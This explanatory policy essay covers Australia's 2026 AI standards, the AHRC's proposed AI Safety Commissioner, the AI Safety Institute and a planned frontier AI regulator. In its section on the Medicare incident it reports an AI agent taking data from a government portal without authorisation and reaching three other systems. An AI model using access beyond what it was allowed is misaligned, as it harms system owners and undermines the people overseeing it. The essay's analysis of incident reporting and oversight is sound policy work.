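On 15 July 2026, seven months after releasing the plan, the government promised mandatory rules of another kind, a set of Australian Standards for AI. Prime Minister Albanese and his colleagues Ayres and Charlton announced them in a media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, which described the standards as building on the government's existing expectations for data centres. A new Office of AI would coordinate the work.

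Much of the announcement concerned electricity. Operators of large data centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they used, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). They would also have to meet water and energy efficiency requirements. In return, the government offered a national framework to simplify approvals.

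Copyright was the other prominent issue. Another law firm, Corrs, reported in *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* that developers would not be able to train AI on Australian creative works without the rights holder's control. The government would not create a copyright exception for text and data mining. Gilbert + Tobin still called copyright reform unresolved. The two accounts are compatible, since ruling out an exception does not settle how creators would license their work or be paid.

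The prime minister's department (PM&C) set out the proposals in a September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026). The requirements for large data centres cover energy, water, costs to consumers, consultation with local communities, and training. The threshold is 30 megawatts, according to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026). Separate conditions for AI training cover safety and security, investment in local research and skills, and support for creative and media workers. Neely reported that the safety conditions included incident reporting for the training of the most advanced ("frontier") models.

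The government added more detail on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills 2026) reported that frontier companies would have six safety and security obligations, including rapid incident reporting and independent evaluation of their models. The headline is premature, because the government does not expect to legislate until early 2027 and has not specified the civil penalties. The same announcement included an AI safety regulator, which iTnews also reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

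### What the standards leave out

Some of the 2024 plan has returned in this narrower form. Guardrail 4 would have required developers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous capabilities, and guardrail 9 would have required companies to tell the government about training runs that might produce them. The planned duties on evaluation and incident reporting have a similar purpose. But the 2024 plan covered all general-purpose models and high-risk uses of other AI, while the 2026 duties would apply to frontier companies.

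The standards have not restored the guardrails closest to the Final Report. The published outlines contain no general duty to tell people about AI decisions or to let them challenge the results. A company that buys a CV scanner, a credit-scoring tool or a system for setting insurance prices, but does not run a large data centre or train a frontier model, would have no duties under the standards.

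Without the guardrails, controls on facial recognition in shops also depend mainly on privacy law and its reform. In 2024 the industry department noted that several national retailers were testing the technology to deal with theft and anti-social behaviour. The department proposed to judge each use by its effects on people, and asked whether the government should ban any uses of AI altogether.

Other measures may fill some of these gaps. In July the government listed consumer protection, privacy, workplace safety and a framework for automated government decisions among its AI safety priorities (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). It also plans a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety from the design stage (Telecompaper, *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities*). By late November it had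 released draft bills on privacy and the duty of care, Neely wrote. These measures have separate timetables, and none is a general set of rules for high-risk AI.

For the rejected job applicant, the nearest change is a privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026. An employer covered by it will have to mention programs like the CV scanner in its privacy policy, but it will not have to tell the applicant that the scanner assessed their CV or explain why it ranked them below someone else.

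## Will Australia get the AI regulator the AHRC asked for?

Australia will not get the regulator the AHRC asked for under present plans. In 2021 the AHRC asked for an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent office that would advise existing regulators and protect human rights but could not penalise anyone. The regulator that the government announced on 10 November 2026 could penalise companies, but only those that develop frontier models. An AI Safety Institute inside the industry department already does part of the work the AHRC intended for the commissioner. The government has not given either body an express human rights mandate.

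### The office the AHRC designed

In recommendation 22, Farthing and colleagues proposed an independent statutory office. Parliament would have to create it by law, so a minister could not abolish it alone. Its purpose would be to promote safety and protect human rights in the development and use of AI, and it would have four functions:

- help regulators build their technical capacity to deal with AI in their own fields
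- monitor and investigate developments and trends in AI, especially where human rights were most at risk
- give policymakers independent expertise on AI and human rights
- issue guidance to government and companies on complying with laws and ethical requirements.

Recommendation 23 allowed the commissioner's office to be new or part of an existing body, but required it to be independent of government in its structure, operations and legislative mandate. The office needed adequate funding, all or most of it from the government. The commissioner would have to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people, and draw on diverse expertise, including by convening an advisory council.

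Neither recommendation would have let the commissioner fine a company, order it to withdraw a product or rule on a complaint. The power to "investigate" would have applied to developments and trends.

The AHRC chose an adviser because AI is used across the whole economy, most of which already has regulators. The AHRC (2021) singled out policing, social security and banking as areas of high risk, and each has its own laws and oversight bodies. Those bodies often lacked staff who could examine an AI system. For example, a bank's software might reject loan applicants from certain suburbs unusually often. A regulator may have full legal authority over the bank but no staff who can test whether the software is using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. The commissioner could have helped with the test and then published guidance for other lenders, while the regulator decided whether to take the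 bank to court.

This design avoids setting up a second authority over banks, hospitals and employers. But it depends on some regulator having jurisdiction and being willing to use it. If no law applied to the developer of a faulty system, the commissioner could only have told policymakers about the gap. The AHRC relied on its other recommendations to strengthen the law, such as the presumption that companies are liable for automated decisions.

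Journalists treated the office as the report's main proposal. Cosmos, a science magazine, called it "prime among" the 38 recommendations, and Sadler mentioned it in the first sentence of a news report.

### From expert group to AI Safety Institute

The AHRC asked for the commissioner again in its July 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI. By then Santow, who had led the 2021 project, had left the AHRC and become a co-director of the Human Technology Institute, which also pressed for an AI commissioner. His continued involvement in the debate is one way the idea could have reached officials, but it doesn't show that they adopted it.

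The government preferred appointing advisers to creating a statutory office. In early 2024 it appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to help with the mandatory guardrails. It then promised a permanent advisory body but dropped the plan. That body might have resembled the advisory council in recommendation 23, but it would have had no commissioner to advise.

The AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025, came closer to what the AHRC asked for. Computer Weekly reported that the government committed about A$30 million to it in the National AI Plan and that it would start in early 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute monitors and tests AI, shares what it learns about risks and harms, and advises ministers, agencies and regulators. Existing regulators remain responsible for dealing with harm in their own fields.

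Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, said the institute would recommend legal changes and ensure that companies complied with relevant laws, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. The department describes a narrower role. The institute helps regulators secure compliance but has no power to compel it.

By July 2026 the institute had begun safety testing of frontier systems and set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency. The partnerships included work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The Attorney-General's Department also listed a completed project on the risks when several AI agents interact.

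The institute supports regulators, monitors AI and advises policymakers, so it has rough counterparts to three of the commissioner's four functions. The fourth is guidance, and the government released voluntary guidelines on AI governance in 2025. In its 2026 fact sheet, the AHRC acknowledged that the institute might partly fill the commissioner's role, but said that the institute's value would depend on its design. It also asked for "adequately resourced oversight".

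The Australian AI Safety Institute falls short of what the AHRC asked for mainly in its independence. In a statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, the industry department says, "We are responsible for the Australian AI Safety Institute." The department promises regulators "independent advice" from the institute, which may well be independent of AI companies. But the department is also trying to expand the use of AI, and Ayres presented the institute partly as a way to revitalise industry and raise productivity. Placing the institute within a department meant it could be set up quickly, without waiting for Parliament, but it has less protection than a statutory office if its findings embarrass the government.

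The Office of AI, which coordinates the national AI standards from within the prime minister's department, is further from the AHRC's model. Central coordination could help because AI falls under many portfolios, but an office that serves the prime minister cannot be an independent check on the government's own use of AI.

### The Medicare incident

The case for a regulator with penalties came from an incident the AHRC had not anticipated. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, took information from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal without authorisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and Reuters, OpenAI became aware of the incident in August but did not notify the government until mid-September, in a five-paragraph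 email to a public inbox. The agent had also reached three other government systems.

The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details, and called the incident minor in terms of privacy. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, reports that the information the agent took has since become public and that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and for its slow response.

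A duty to report incidents could have shortened the delay between OpenAI's discovery in August and its email in September, but it would not have helped in the weeks after 18 June when the company did not know what its agent had done. That required better monitoring. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

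Parliament had set up that inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in August, before the government knew of the breach. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarised. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. To train models in Australia, companies would have to give security agencies early access to new models. The committee also proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI.

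Even this letter led to a dispute about independence. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter before it went to the prime minister. It also reported one senator's concern about interference. The episode involved a parliamentary committee, but a regulator that reports on government agencies could face similar pressure.

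### The regulator announced in November

Albanese announced the regulator on 10 November. Legislation will establish it and set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
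- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that did not meet the requirements. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The regulator would therefore depend on an institute inside a government department to test the models.

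On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident. The prime minister's department led the review with the Office of AI, the institute, Services Australia and the national cybersecurity agencies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

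Some of the recommendations commit the government to little. Recommendation 3 is to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety problems, including cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Such advice is easy to accept, as the response to the Robodebt royal commission had shown. But the government went further on the day by including rapid notification among the duties it plans to legislate.

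In Recommendation 4, the reviewers suggested protections for companies that report, similar to the existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information a company shares about a cyber incident. They wanted to encourage companies to disclose near misses as well as actual breaches.

Recommendation 8, on criminal law, could have the opposite effect, because a company that fears prosecution has more reason to keep quiet about an incident. The recommendation asks officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The two recommendations will need careful drafting to work together. One solution would be to protect the contents of reports made promptly while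 making it an offence to conceal an incident, but the government has not said what it will do.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". This is a serious objection to a regulator whose main announced sanction is financial. How serious depends on the size of the penalties, which the government has not set, and on whether the regulator can also restrict a company's access to the Australian market.

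The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, was more concerned about staffing. It asked the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. The AHRC had raised a similar problem in 2021, when it made technical capacity the first of the commissioner's functions. A regulator that could impose large penalties but had few skilled investigators would have to rely on companies' own accounts of what their models had done.

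Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. The late notice probably would have, based on the published outline. Whether the breach itself would have broken them depends on how the legislation defines adequate security controls.

### How the three bodies compare

| | AI Safety Commissioner (2021 proposal) | AI Safety Institute | Regulator announced in November 2026 |
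|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent of government in structure, operations and mandate | Part of the industry department | Not yet specified |
| Statutory basis | Would need an Act; never created | No Act of its own | Planned legislation |
| Functions | Support regulators, monitor AI, advise on policy, issue guidance | Monitor and test AI, advise ministers and regulators | Enforce safety and security duties on frontier AI companies |
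| Penalties | None proposed | None | "Significant" financial penalties, amounts not set |
| Human rights mandate | Yes, with regard for vulnerable and marginalised people | None stated; supports legal standards on fairness and transparency | None announced |

The planned regulator would have much more power over OpenAI than the commissioner proposed in 2021. That commissioner could have studied the Medicare incident as part of a trend and advised ministers on it, but could not have required OpenAI to report the incident or punished the company for the delay.

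The commissioner the AHRC asked for would have been more useful than the planned regulator to a person treated unfairly by a hiring tool or a welfare system. The planned regulator would have no role unless the case also involved a frontier company's breach of its duties. The commissioner could not have decided the complaint either, but it could have helped the responsible regulator examine the system. The Robodebt royal commission also wanted the government to consider having a body audit automated decisions. The planned regulator would not fill that role, because it would oversee companies rather than government agencies.

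The two models are compatible. A commissioner could advise the frontier regulator as well as all the other regulators, or Parliament could give the frontier regulator some of the commissioner's functions. This second option would be cheaper, but a body set up to investigate security failures at a few very large companies might pay little attention to discrimination by small ones.

### Where the plan stands

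As of December 2026, no law has established the regulator. Reuters reported in November that the government planned to introduce its AI legislation in Parliament in 2027, which is slightly more cautious than the forecast Albanese and colleagues gave in July.

The joint committee delivered its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It recommended a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI alongside the proposed regulator, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI tools, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government has not yet decided on these proposals. A permanent committee could question the regulator in public and give it some protection from ministers, but it would not replace independence written into the regulator's own Act.

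The government has not said who will appoint the head of the regulator, whether a minister will be able to direct it, or how much money it will have. Recommendation 23 was meant to settle these matters in advance, and the bill will have to deal with them.
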